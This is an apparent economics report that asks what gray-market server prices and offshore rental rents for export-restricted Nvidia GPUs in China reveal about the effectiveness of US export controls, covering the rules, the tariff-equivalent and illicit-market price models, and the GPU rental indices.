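# Gray-Market Rental Prices of Restricted GPUs as a Measure of Export-Control Effectiveness

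## Which GPUs are restricted and how buyers still obtain them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some Chinese companies still buy them on the gray market, from traders outside the maker's authorized channels, and others rent them remotely from data centers abroad. Nobody can directly count the chips that get through, so analysts use prices to judge whether the restrictions work. If they do, a firm in Shanghai should pay more than a firm in Texas for the same machine or the same hour of computing.

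### Chips, servers and GPU-hours

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same kind of arithmetic also suits AI. Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the data-center models discussed here, and they are usually sold in servers. In this trade, a server is one machine with eight GPUs, fast links between them, and the ordinary processors, memory and cooling they need. The price quoted for "an H200 server" therefore covers eight H200s and the rest of the machine.

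Five models matter most, and the letter at the front of each name stands for its generation.

| GPU | Generation | On the market from about | US licence policy for sales to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 | Case by case, under conditions |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | Case by case, under conditions |
| H200 | Hopper, with more and faster memory than the H100 | 2024 | Case by case, under conditions |
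| B200 | Blackwell | Turn of 2024–25 | Presumption of denial |
| B300 | Blackwell, with more memory than the B200 | 2025 | Presumption of denial |

A company can buy such a server or rent one. The buyer pays once, then pays for electricity, space and repairs, and bears the risk that the machine loses its value when the next generation arrives. The renter pays for use alone and leaves those costs and risks to the owner. Rents come in two common forms: a price per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour) and a price per server per month. To compare them, divide the monthly rent by 8 GPUs and by 730 hours, since a year of 8,760 hours has twelve months of 730:

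price per GPU-hour = monthly server rent ÷ (8 × 730) = monthly server rent ÷ 5,840

A hypothetical eight-GPU server rented at $20,000 a month costs about $3.42 per GPU-hour. This figure is only roughly comparable to an hourly rental price, because a monthly customer also pays for idle hours and often gets a lower rate for the commitment.

### The US rules up to mid-2026

A restricted GPU is one that a seller may not ship to China or certain other countries without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, mainly through licensing. BIS refuses nearly all applications it reviews under a presumption of denial, but an exporter has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review.

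The first controls on AI chips, issued on October 7, 2022, covered the A100 and H100. BIS justified the controls on the grounds that such chips could be used for weapons development, military modernization and surveillance. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that Nvidia slowed the link between GPUs in these versions from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

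A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by bringing the A800 and H800 under control. The rule, in force from November 17, 2023, also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to chips going to foreign subsidiaries of firms headquartered in China, such as a subsidiary in Malaysia. Nvidia then cut the H100 back further to make the H20, whose memory still made it useful for running trained models.

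In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could get chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and North Korea stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule would also have limited Chinese access to rented computing in other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and BIS never enforced it, so it could have affected prices only through traders' expectations.

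The administration then blocked the weaker H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and cleared the much stronger H200 in December, according to Feith's paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December decision into law on January 15, 2026. It moved chips below two technical limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The limits are a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H200 qualifies for case-by-case review because it does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 15,800, and has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200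 and B300 exceed both limits.

Under the license conditions, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the amount of a product that it ships to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The US government also takes 25%, which it collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from the factories in Taiwan, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. A licensed H200 may therefore cost more in China than in the United States even without smuggling.

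### Beijing's block on the H200

For months, the opening produced almost no sales. In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In mid-July, another official, Jeffrey Kessler, still described exports as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

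By then much of the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips and controls what they import. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May. In July the Chinese government was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

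As a result, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed chip there already has US approval and is waiting for Chinese import approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to check. It is below the ceiling of one million chips (ten firms at 100,000 each), but it is consistent with Kessler's testimony only if nearly all the chips arrived after mid-July or came through channels that the testimony left out.

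H200 prices are harder to use as a measure of export-control effectiveness, because a high price for an H200 server in Shanghai in late 2026 reflects China's import policy as well as US export policy, and perhaps China's policy more. Blackwell server prices are a clearer measure because the US still bans the export of those servers to China.

### How Chinese firms get computing power

Chinese companies can get computing power in several ways, and the large companies combine them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, taken delivery of H200s, and joined in a very large order for a weaker chip that needs no special permission.

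**Gray-market servers in China.** Traders bring restricted GPUs into China without the legally required approvals and sell them there, mostly as whole servers. Buyers may use the servers themselves or rent them out, so the gray market also supplies a rental market inside China. US officials suspect some sizeable companies of taking part. They believe one of these, the Singapore firm Megaspeed, passed on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The term "smuggled" covers more than one offence. A B200 server in Shenzhen almost certainly got there in breach of US rules, while an H200 server may have evaded Beijing's import approval, the terms of an American licence, or both. Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s were reaching the mainland by indirect routes.

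In offshore rental, a Chinese customer uses GPUs over a network while they stay in a data center outside China. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore rent from a Malaysian company the same GPUs that its own Malaysian subsidiary could not import without a licence. BIS confirmed that such subsidiaries need a licence in guidance of May 31, 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes.

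Chinese firms have rented large numbers of advanced chips abroad. Tan (2026) gives several examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms came to dominate that rental market. Tan points out that individual rentals can be less significant than they look, since 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

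Offshore rental is best described as largely lawful before November 2026, when a new rule required licences for data centers that supply Chinese firms on a large scale. Certain AI training for military or intelligence purposes already needed a licence, as 황 (2026) noted in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, a Korean news report published shortly before the rule appeared. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the new rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. For most of the period, though, the rent that a Chinese customer paid in Malaysia was an ordinary commercial price, not a gray-market price.

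**Permitted and older Nvidia chips.** Chinese companies still own A800s and H800s from before November 2023, and H20s from later. Stockpiling helped because new controls take time to write, and buyers who see one coming can order ahead, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Nvidia also still sells chips that fall below the limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of one such chip, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to the Reuters report on the Hong Kong stockpile. An order that large suggests that a weaker, legal chip can replace a restricted one for a good deal of work.

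Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative to restricted Nvidia GPUs. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection by the market-research firm TrendForce that domestic makers would take half of China's AI-chip market in 2026. The Chinese government wants companies to prefer domestic chips for inference, the running of finished models. These chips remain a poorer substitute for training because they do not yet match some of the capabilities of Nvidia's H200. Their quality directly affects prices, since having a tolerable alternative limits how much buyers will pay for an Nvidia server.

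Offshore rental and licensed sales both raise the problem of identifying the customer. In customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, a seller or cloud provider checks a customer's identity and who owns or controls it. Under the January 2026 rule, an importer of licensed H200s in China must screen its own customers, including those who only rent the chips remotely, so that no barred party gains access (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there.

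As long as remote access did not count as an export, US export rules gave data centers in third countries such as Japan or Indonesia little reason to turn away Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule changed this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects data centers, exporters and foreign chip factories to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Six months earlier, Tan doubted that such checks would be easy. A customer can hide its real owner or spread its work over several sites, BIS has few staff to spare, and most of the burden and cost would fall on cloud providers. Providers would presumably pass some of that cost on through higher rents, including to customers the controls do not target.

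Each of these routes has its own price, and some of those prices are reported in the press or in a published index. What can we infer from them about the controls?

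## What a price gap measures in economic theory

Economists start from the law of one price, which holds that if people can trade freely and know what others charge, the same good costs the same everywhere, apart from transport and tax. Arbitrage, buying where a good is cheap and selling where it is expensive, keeps prices together. If a server costs $500,000 in Texas and $600,000 in Shenzhen, and shipping and tax come to $40,000, a trader who moves one server earns $60,000. As other traders do the same, their purchases raise the price in Texas and their sales lower it in Shenzhen, until the trade is no longer profitable. If a wide gap lasts for months, something must be blocking the trade or making it expensive.

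A worldwide AI boom raises GPU rental prices in both Shenzhen and Texas, so a high price in Shenzhen has to be compared with the US price. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that B300 rents in China rose by almost 10% in the weeks after mid-November 2026. The US rent had fallen by about 7% since October, so a global shortage cannot explain both movements.

### Expressing the gap as a tariff

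Trade economists met the same problem when they tried to measure the effects of import quotas on clothing and sugar. *Estimating Tariff Equivalents of Nontariff Barriers* (Linkins and Arce, 1994), a US International Trade Commission paper, defines a non-tariff barrier as any measure other than a tariff that distorts trade. It calculates the barrier's effect on price as the restricted product's market price minus the price it would have had without the restriction. This difference, as a percentage of the unrestricted price, is the tariff equivalent, meaning the tariff that would have made the product equally expensive.

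Deardorff and Stern, in *Measurement of Nontariff Barriers* (1998), assessed the methods for doing this, and Ferrantino (2006), in *Quantifying the Trade and Economic Effects of Non-Tariff Measures*, brought the survey up to date for the OECD. The simplest version of the price-gap formula is:

tariff equivalent = (price in the restricted market ÷ benchmark price) − (1 + tax rate + transport rate)

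Suppose a server costs $1,200,000 in Shenzhen and $500,000 in Texas, and that ordinary import taxes and transport add 13% and 2% of the Texas price. The Shenzhen price is 2.4 times the Texas price. Subtracting 1.15 for the server, taxes and transport leaves 1.25, so the controls cost the buyer as much as a 125% tariff would. If the smuggler pays no import tax, the smuggling chain also keeps that 13%, which leaves it with 138% of the Texas price after paying for the server and transport.

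The prices in the formula should exclude ordinary dealers' margins, which can be large. Ferrantino cites a Barbie doll that cost about $1 in labour and materials in China and sold for about $10 in the United States, with shipping, wholesaling and retailing making up most of the difference. Shipping and handling are a much smaller share of the price of a half-million-dollar server. An analyst should keep most of gray-market brokers' margins in the prices, because most of these brokers would have no work if Nvidia could sell directly to buyers in Shenzhen.

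The measured gap also depends on where along the route the analyst takes the benchmark price. Deardorff and Stern's fuller formulas cover a good's price from the factory gate to the port, through customs and on to the wholesaler, and allow for both exporters and importers profiting from the barrier. Suppose a reseller in Malaysia buys the $500,000 server and sells it to a smuggler for $700,000. The Shenzhen price of $1,200,000 is only 1.7 times the Malaysian price, but that ratio leaves out the reseller's $200,000, which is still an effect of the controls even though someone outside China collects it.

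Economists can sometimes observe this profit directly. Under the old textile quotas, Hong Kong firms could buy and sell the right to export to the United States, and Linkins and Arce describe how the Commission used the price of that right. If a shirt entered the United States at $10 and the quota for it cost $2, the shirt would have cost $8 without the restriction, so the quota was equivalent to a 25% tax. GPU smugglers have no such permit to trade, so analysts have to infer the profit from the price of the whole machine.

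That inference treats the US price as the price Chinese buyers would pay without the controls. Linkins and Arce say this holds only if the two products are perfect substitutes and foreign suppliers can deliver any quantity at the going price, and that these conditions are rarely met. A gray-market server without the maker's support is a worse product than the same machine in Texas. And if Nvidia cannot quickly make more chips, lifting the controls would add Chinese demand to a limited supply and raise the US price. If the common price without controls were $650,000, Chinese buyers paying $1,200,000 would be paying 85% more because of the controls, although the measured gap is 140% before tax and transport. The rest of the gap exists because the controls lower the price for buyers elsewhere.

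Attribution is harder still when several barriers apply at once. The cap on licensed H200 exports to China works like a quota. In theory, a quota raises the price only when it is full or nearly full. The Commission ran its textile estimates with thresholds of 80% and 90% because exporters who are unsure how much quota remains hold back early. Nvidia had shipped so few H200s by July 2026 that the cap cannot explain a high H200 price in China before then. Beijing's import policy is a more likely explanation. Ferrantino also points out that where several measures jointly stop a trade, removing one may change nothing, even if their combined price gap is large. Relaxing Washington's H200 rules might therefore not lower the Shenzhen price.

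A tariff equivalent also doesn't match a real tariff in every respect. Deardorff and Stern's *Measurement of Non-Tariff Barriers*, in its OECD working paper version, warns that measures that are equivalent by one indicator will differ by another. With a real 125% tariff, the government would collect $625,000 on each server, and buyers could import as many as they wanted at the price including the tariff. Under a ban, private traders get the money, and buyers can get only as many servers as the traders can bring in.

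### Middlemen, legal risk and scarcity

The price gap consists of middlemen's costs, compensation for legal risk, and scarcity rent. Scarcity rent is income beyond what a seller needs to stay in the trade, and is unrelated to GPU rental. High costs and high risk mean that enforcement makes smuggling difficult, while a large scarcity rent means that some sellers are making large profits and others will want to enter the trade.

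Middlemen do some real work. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese business magazine, describes sellers of B300 servers who cannot tell genuine buyers from rivals and onlookers, and who fear being reported. Each extra broker further distances the sellers from that risk and expects a fee. Illegal traders also cannot go to court over a broken contract, and they may choose slow or roundabout methods because these are harder for the authorities to watch.

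The central idea of Reuter and Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986), a study of the American drug trade, is that drug dealers expect to be paid for risking prison, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar but safer work. GPU smugglers also face a real legal risk, but enforcement is slow. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal against chip trafficking, notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

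Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, put these costs into one formula. In a competitive market without scarcity rent,

price = (legal cost + avoidance cost + p × punishment) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch a shipment, and the punishment is the monetary value of fines and prison per unit. The division by 1 − p accounts for confiscation, because smugglers who lose one server in ten have to recover the cost of all ten from the nine they sell.

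Suppose the server costs $500,000 legally, avoiding detection costs $100,000, the chance of being caught is 10%, and the punishment is equivalent to a $1 million fine. The price is then about $778,000. Of the $278,000 gap, $100,000 covers avoidance, $67,000 covers expected confiscation, and $111,000 covers expected punishment.

Prices in China have gone far beyond this. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices at five to six times the US level. With the same costs and punishment, smugglers would have to lose about 54% of their servers to justify a price of even $2.5 million. If they lost only one in ten, the punishment would have to be equivalent to losing $16.5 million per server caught. Neither seems likely. If buyers actually pay such a price, a good part of it must be scarcity rent, unless avoidance costs far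 more than assumed here.

In the basic model of Becker and colleagues, scarcity rent does not last, because new smugglers enter until the price just covers their costs. But entry takes time. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) compares sudden shortages in illegal markets with two oil shocks. Motorists could always buy fuel when oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, but during the 1973 embargo fuel was sometimes unavailable at any price. A GPU market with a shortage like that of 1973 might have very high quotes and hardly any sales.

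The theory also bears on whether to state the gap in dollars or as a ratio. Caulkins and Reuter describe two ways a change in a drug's import price might affect its retail price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 at retail, and the border price rises by half. If dealers' costs depend on quantity, the retail price rises by roughly the same $25,000, to $525,000. If their costs depend on value, as with the risk of theft, the retail price also rises by half, to $750,000. Historical drug prices do not establish which account is correct.

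Suppose a GPU server costs $500,000 in Texas and smuggling it into China adds a flat $500,000. The Chinese price is then twice the US price. If the Texas price rises to $600,000, the ratio falls to 1.83, even though smuggling has become no easier. If smuggling costs instead rise in proportion to the server's price, the ratio stays at 2 and the dollar gap widens to $600,000. An analyst who does not know which kind of cost dominates should look at both the ratio and the dollar gap.

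### Three rents for one GPU-hour

A similar comparison works for rentals, where the same GPU-hour can have three prices: one inside China, one offshore for Chinese customers, and one offshore for everyone else. These might be, for example, $7.00, $4.50 and $4.00.

The 50-cent gap between the two offshore rents is an estimate of the cost of screening customers, including staff, paperwork and the legal risk to the provider of accepting a Chinese customer. The $2.50 gap between the rent in China and the offshore rent for Chinese customers is an estimate of the extra cost of getting the chips into China. Both estimates require rents for the same GPU, with similar contract lengths and comparable network connections. Otherwise, the analyst may attribute a price difference to the controls when it comes from a discount for a five-year commitment.

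Screening may also account for only part of the first gap. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Nvidia imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners. If Chinese firms compete for a limited share of the machines, they may bid up the rental prices they pay even where checking an identity costs almost nothing. The gap would then include scarcity rent as well as the cost of screening, so it would give only an upper bound on that cost.

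Offshore rental also limits what owners in China can charge. A firm that can use either will not pay $7.00 at home when it can get the same service for $4.50 abroad. It pays the higher rent only if its data must stay in China, the foreign connection is too slow, or it cannot pass the screening. Closing the offshore route removes this limit, so rents inside China can jump even if as many servers cross the border as before.

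Rents can also be lower in China than offshore. Once servers are in China, their owners compete for local customers, and sending the machines back out is costly and risky. If local demand is weaker than expected, rents can fall below the offshore level and stay there for some time. While that lasts, smugglers have little reason to bring in more servers for rental, but owners keep running the existing ones because they have already paid for them. Rents in China can therefore be below the offshore level even when controls make a new server much more expensive.

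### From the price of a server to a rent

Anyone who buys a server to rent it out has to earn back its cost, which links the two kinds of price:

monthly rent = purchase price × (annual interest + annual depreciation) ÷ 12 + monthly running costs

Interest is what the owner pays on a loan, or could have earned on the money elsewhere. Depreciation is the share of the purchase price that the server loses each year, so it depends on the expected resale price. Dividing the result by 5,840 gives the rent per GPU-hour for a server that is rented all the time. If the server is idle for part of the month, that figure is divided by the share of hours rented.

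At a purchase price of $500,000, with 10% interest, 25% depreciation and $3,000 a month for electricity, space and repairs, the owner needs $14,583 + $3,000 = $17,583 a month, or about $3.01 per GPU-hour. Depreciation of 25% corresponds to selling the server for $125,000 after three years. Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

| Assumption changed | Rent needed per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
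| None | $3.01 |
| Server idle 20% of the time | $3.76 |
| Resale for $250,000 after three years | $2.42 |
| No resale value after three years | $3.61 |
| Purchase price of $2.5 million, 25% depreciation | $13.00 |

The last line shows the rent that a gray-market server price of five times the US level would require. If actual rents in China were only $7.00, solving the same calculation for depreciation would give about 8% a year. Perhaps owners expect the shortage to continue and hope to resell at a high price. They may also have bought their servers earlier for much less, or the $2.5 million may be a quote that few buyers accept. Comparing rents with server prices can show that two figures are inconsistent, but not which of these explanations is correct.

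Expected policy changes affect the calculation because legal sales would sharply reduce the resale value of a smuggled server. According to 方, President Trump has suggested that the US might allow Blackwell sales to China within two to three years, once newer hardware is out. A buyer who pays $2.5 million for a server and expects to sell it for $250,000 after three years faces depreciation of 30% a year and needs to earn $14.78 per GPU-hour. The yearly cost of owning a smuggled server also includes the risk of confiscation, in addition to interest and depreciation.

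The formula works better for comparisons than for predicting the level of rents. 财经杂志 puts the US factory price of a B300 server at about $550,000, which gives $3.26 per GPU-hour on the original assumptions. 方 reports a US rent of $7.19 for late November 2026. Idle time alone would explain that difference only if servers stood idle more than half the time. More likely, US rents also included some scarcity rent, or many providers had higher costs than the example allows for.

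### What a higher price says about quantity

A control on chips is supposed to reduce the number that Chinese buyers get. How far a higher price does this depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If elasticity is the same at every price,

new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

If demand is unchanged, doubling the price cuts purchases by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 50% at an elasticity of 1. Becker and colleagues report a central estimate of about 0.5 for illegal drugs, but they say none of the estimates are reliable. Demand for smuggled GPUs should be more elastic among buyers who can rent offshore or use Chinese chips than among those who need Nvidia chips inside China.

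Demand for computing power has grown, however. If Chinese firms want twice as many GPUs at any given price and the price also doubles, purchases rise by 41% at an elasticity of 0.5 and stay level at an elasticity of 1. If demand triples instead and the price still doubles, purchases rise by 112% and 50%, respectively. A doubled price can therefore accompany a sharp fall in imports, no change, or more than twice as many chips.

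Smugglers' revenue may rise even when imports fall. If demand is unchanged and its elasticity is 0.5, doubling the price reduces the number of servers bought by 29% but increases spending on them by 41%. Becker and colleagues show that in such cases tougher enforcement draws more resources into the illegal trade, because smugglers' total costs rise with their revenue in a competitive market.

### How enforcement rewards the smugglers who escape it

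In the earlier example, a server smuggled at a 10% risk sold for about $778,000. If the punishment doubles to $2 million, the price rises to about $889,000 because smugglers demand compensation for the larger expected loss. Costs stay the same for those who are not caught, so their profit per server rises from $178,000 to $289,000. Smugglers gain nothing on average, since these higher profits only offset the heavier losses of those who are caught. But the trade becomes more attractive to anyone who expects to be luckier or more careful than the average smuggler.

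Many newcomers to the trade may not calculate this way. *Limited Rationality and Supply Reduction* (2003) begins its account of Reuter and Kleiman's argument with the premise that people sell drugs mainly to make money. 财经杂志 found that former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners have rushed into the B300 trade to make money too, but that many barely understand the business and most earn nothing. If they underestimate the legal risk, they will accept less money for taking it than the theory predicts, and the price will understate that risk.

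A ban on quantity creates this reward more readily than a tax does. *The economics of compute export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 25% charge on licensed H200s barely reduces the incentive to smuggle when restricted buyers will pay a premium of several hundred percent. After the rules tightened in October 2023, smugglers entered the market roughly as theory predicts. At the end of that year, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought that smugglers were moving relatively few chips but expected larger operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, recounts that by 2024 reporters had found widespread evidence of banned chips in China.

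The price also depends on which smugglers the authorities pursue. Becker and colleagues distinguish suppliers who can only just cover their costs from efficient ones who would stay in business at a lower price. Raising costs for the first group drives some of them out and pushes the price up, while raising an efficient supplier's costs mostly reduces that supplier's profit. A costly campaign against a large dealer may therefore have little effect on the Shenzhen price as long as the dealer keeps operating.

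Evidence from drug markets suggests that prices are an unreliable measure of enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a US cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for purity, fell by three-quarters. They suggest that the industry's growth may have lowered its costs. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, conclude that prohibition itself raises prices far above the likely legal level, but find little evidence that extra enforcement raises them further. If the same is true of GPUs, a large price gap could be evidence that the ban matters but reveal little about the effect of the latest crackdown, and a shrinking gap could mean that smugglers have become better organized.

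The comparison with cocaine has limits, because the supply of GPUs is much easier to control at its source. A kilogram of cocaine costs very little in Colombia, and when the authorities destroy one farmer's coca, another farmer can grow more. Nvidia makes most of the restricted GPUs, and a smuggler cannot get a B300 from another producer. Pressure on Nvidia's distributors could therefore restrict supply in a way that pressure on coca growers never has.

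Trade economists have dealt with the ambiguity of prices by using trade volumes as well, as in the combined method of Gourdon, Cadot and van Tongeren (2018), in *Estimating Ad-Valorem Equivalent of Non-Tariff Measures*. For restricted GPUs, the direction of both changes already narrows down the explanation:

| | Fewer GPUs reach Chinese buyers | More GPUs reach Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap widens | Supply has tightened. The US controls are probably working, unless Beijing's import policy caused the shortage. | Demand has grown faster than supply. The controls may make GPUs more expensive, but they are not reducing the number that arrive. |
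| Price gap narrows | Demand has weakened, perhaps because buyers have moved to Chinese chips or offshore rental. | Supply has become easier, through looser rules, weaker enforcement or more efficient smuggling. |

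## Rental indices outside China and the choice of benchmark

Any estimate of the price gap for rented GPUs needs an unrestricted rent for comparison, but the rental market has no single price. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) faced this problem in August 2026, when it considered contracts that would let traders bet on the price of computing power and issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), the CFTC is concerned that the market is fragmented, that buyers and sellers agree most prices in private, and that a GPU-hour may not yet be a standard product.

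Two kinds of company rent out GPUs on a large scale. Hyperscalers are the giant general-purpose clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller and specialize in GPUs. Customers of either can rent on demand, paying a posted hourly price and leaving at any time. Interruptible capacity is normally cheaper because the provider may take the machine back. Customers who need GPUs for months or years usually negotiate a contract. "Spot" is ambiguous because cloud companies use it for interruptible capacity, while traders use it for the price of anything delivered now.

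### How the indices are built

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, asks more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers each month what a one-year H100 contract costs, and publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of the answers. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), the firm checks the answers against completed transactions, including a few it arranged itself. A survey can capture negotiated prices that never appear online. However, outsiders cannot check the answers, and a provider with GPUs to rent out benefits if others believe rents are rising.

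Ornn, a start-up that compiles GPU prices, bases its index on completed deals. BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* describes the index as a record of the prices data centers and their customers negotiated, adjusted for differences in hardware. These are spot prices in the traders' sense. A completed deal is better evidence than an asking price, but when few machines are available, a handful of desperate buyers can raise the average.

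Liquid Compute, a New York start-up, tracks more than 200 data-center companies. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports Liquid Compute's B300 figures without giving a contract length or explaining how the company combines the prices. This is a serious drawback because much of the discussion of B300 rents in late 2026 uses this index.

CF Benchmarks' draft *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) describes the most detailed method. Every hour, the index collects on-demand list prices for a single H100 from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, excluding hyperscalers. Each listing counts equally, except that no provider may have more than 25% of the weight. Suppose one provider has 12 of 20 listings, all at $2.00, and four others have the remaining eight, all at $3.00. The plain average is $2.40. With the cap, the large provider counts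 for a quarter of the index, which rises to $2.75, about 15% higher.

The draft also drops any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted value, until that price is within 30% of the median for the remaining providers. If fewer than five providers are left, the index repeats its previous value. These rules keep out typing errors, but they could also hide a real overnight jump, so the index might stay flat in the first hours after a new export rule even if rental prices had moved.

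A second SemiAnalysis index, the hourly composite, has similar safeguards. According to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it averages prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, gives hyperscalers more weight, and mixes in the contract survey for the H100.

Large financial companies are also planning futures on GPU rents or publishing GPU prices. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes planned futures on on-demand H100 and B200 rents outside the hyperscalers, using prices compiled by the data company Silicon Data. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. Chowdhry's (2026) *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* reports a similar plan for Ornn's index. On December 1, 2026, S&P Global's commodity-price service, Platts, began publishing 16 daily US prices. 吳's (2026) *標普全球推出首批 GPU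 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* reports that they cover four GPUs, each on demand and interruptible, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million tokens (pieces of text) that a model produces.

| Index | Data | Contract length | GPUs | Compiler's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, contract | Monthly survey | One year | H100; others for subscribers | Sells price data and connects buyers with providers |
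| SemiAnalysis, composite | Provider prices, plus the survey for the H100 | Mixed | H100, A100, B200 | Same |
| Ornn | Completed deals | Spot | A100, H100, H200, B200, gaming-class RTX chips | Wants traders to use futures on its index |
| Liquid Compute | Prices from over 200 data-center companies | Not stated | B300 | Is building an exchange for computing capacity |
| Silicon Data | Neocloud rents | On demand | H100, B200 | Has a trading firm, DRW, as a backer; supplies the index for futures |
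| CF Benchmarks, draft | List prices | On demand | H100 | Licenses indices for financial products |
| Platts | Daily price assessments | On demand and interruptible | H100, H200, B200, B300 | Sells price data |

CME Group (2026) disclosed DRW's backing when it announced an October launch for the futures, subject to regulatory review. A company whose index settles futures has some reason to get the level right, because traders who lose money on a bad index will stop using it. But it also benefits from talk of large price swings, which make futures more attractive. The survey's weakness is that SemiAnalysis was also helping AI companies find GPUs to rent when it forecast in spring 2026 that rents would probably keep rising. Later prices matched the forecast, but it is still better to check a survey of market insiders against completed deals.

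### Rents from 2023 to October 2026

The H100 has the longest public record. SemiAnalysis gives these rents in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | One-year contract, middle half of answers | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 | 5.78 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 3.60 |
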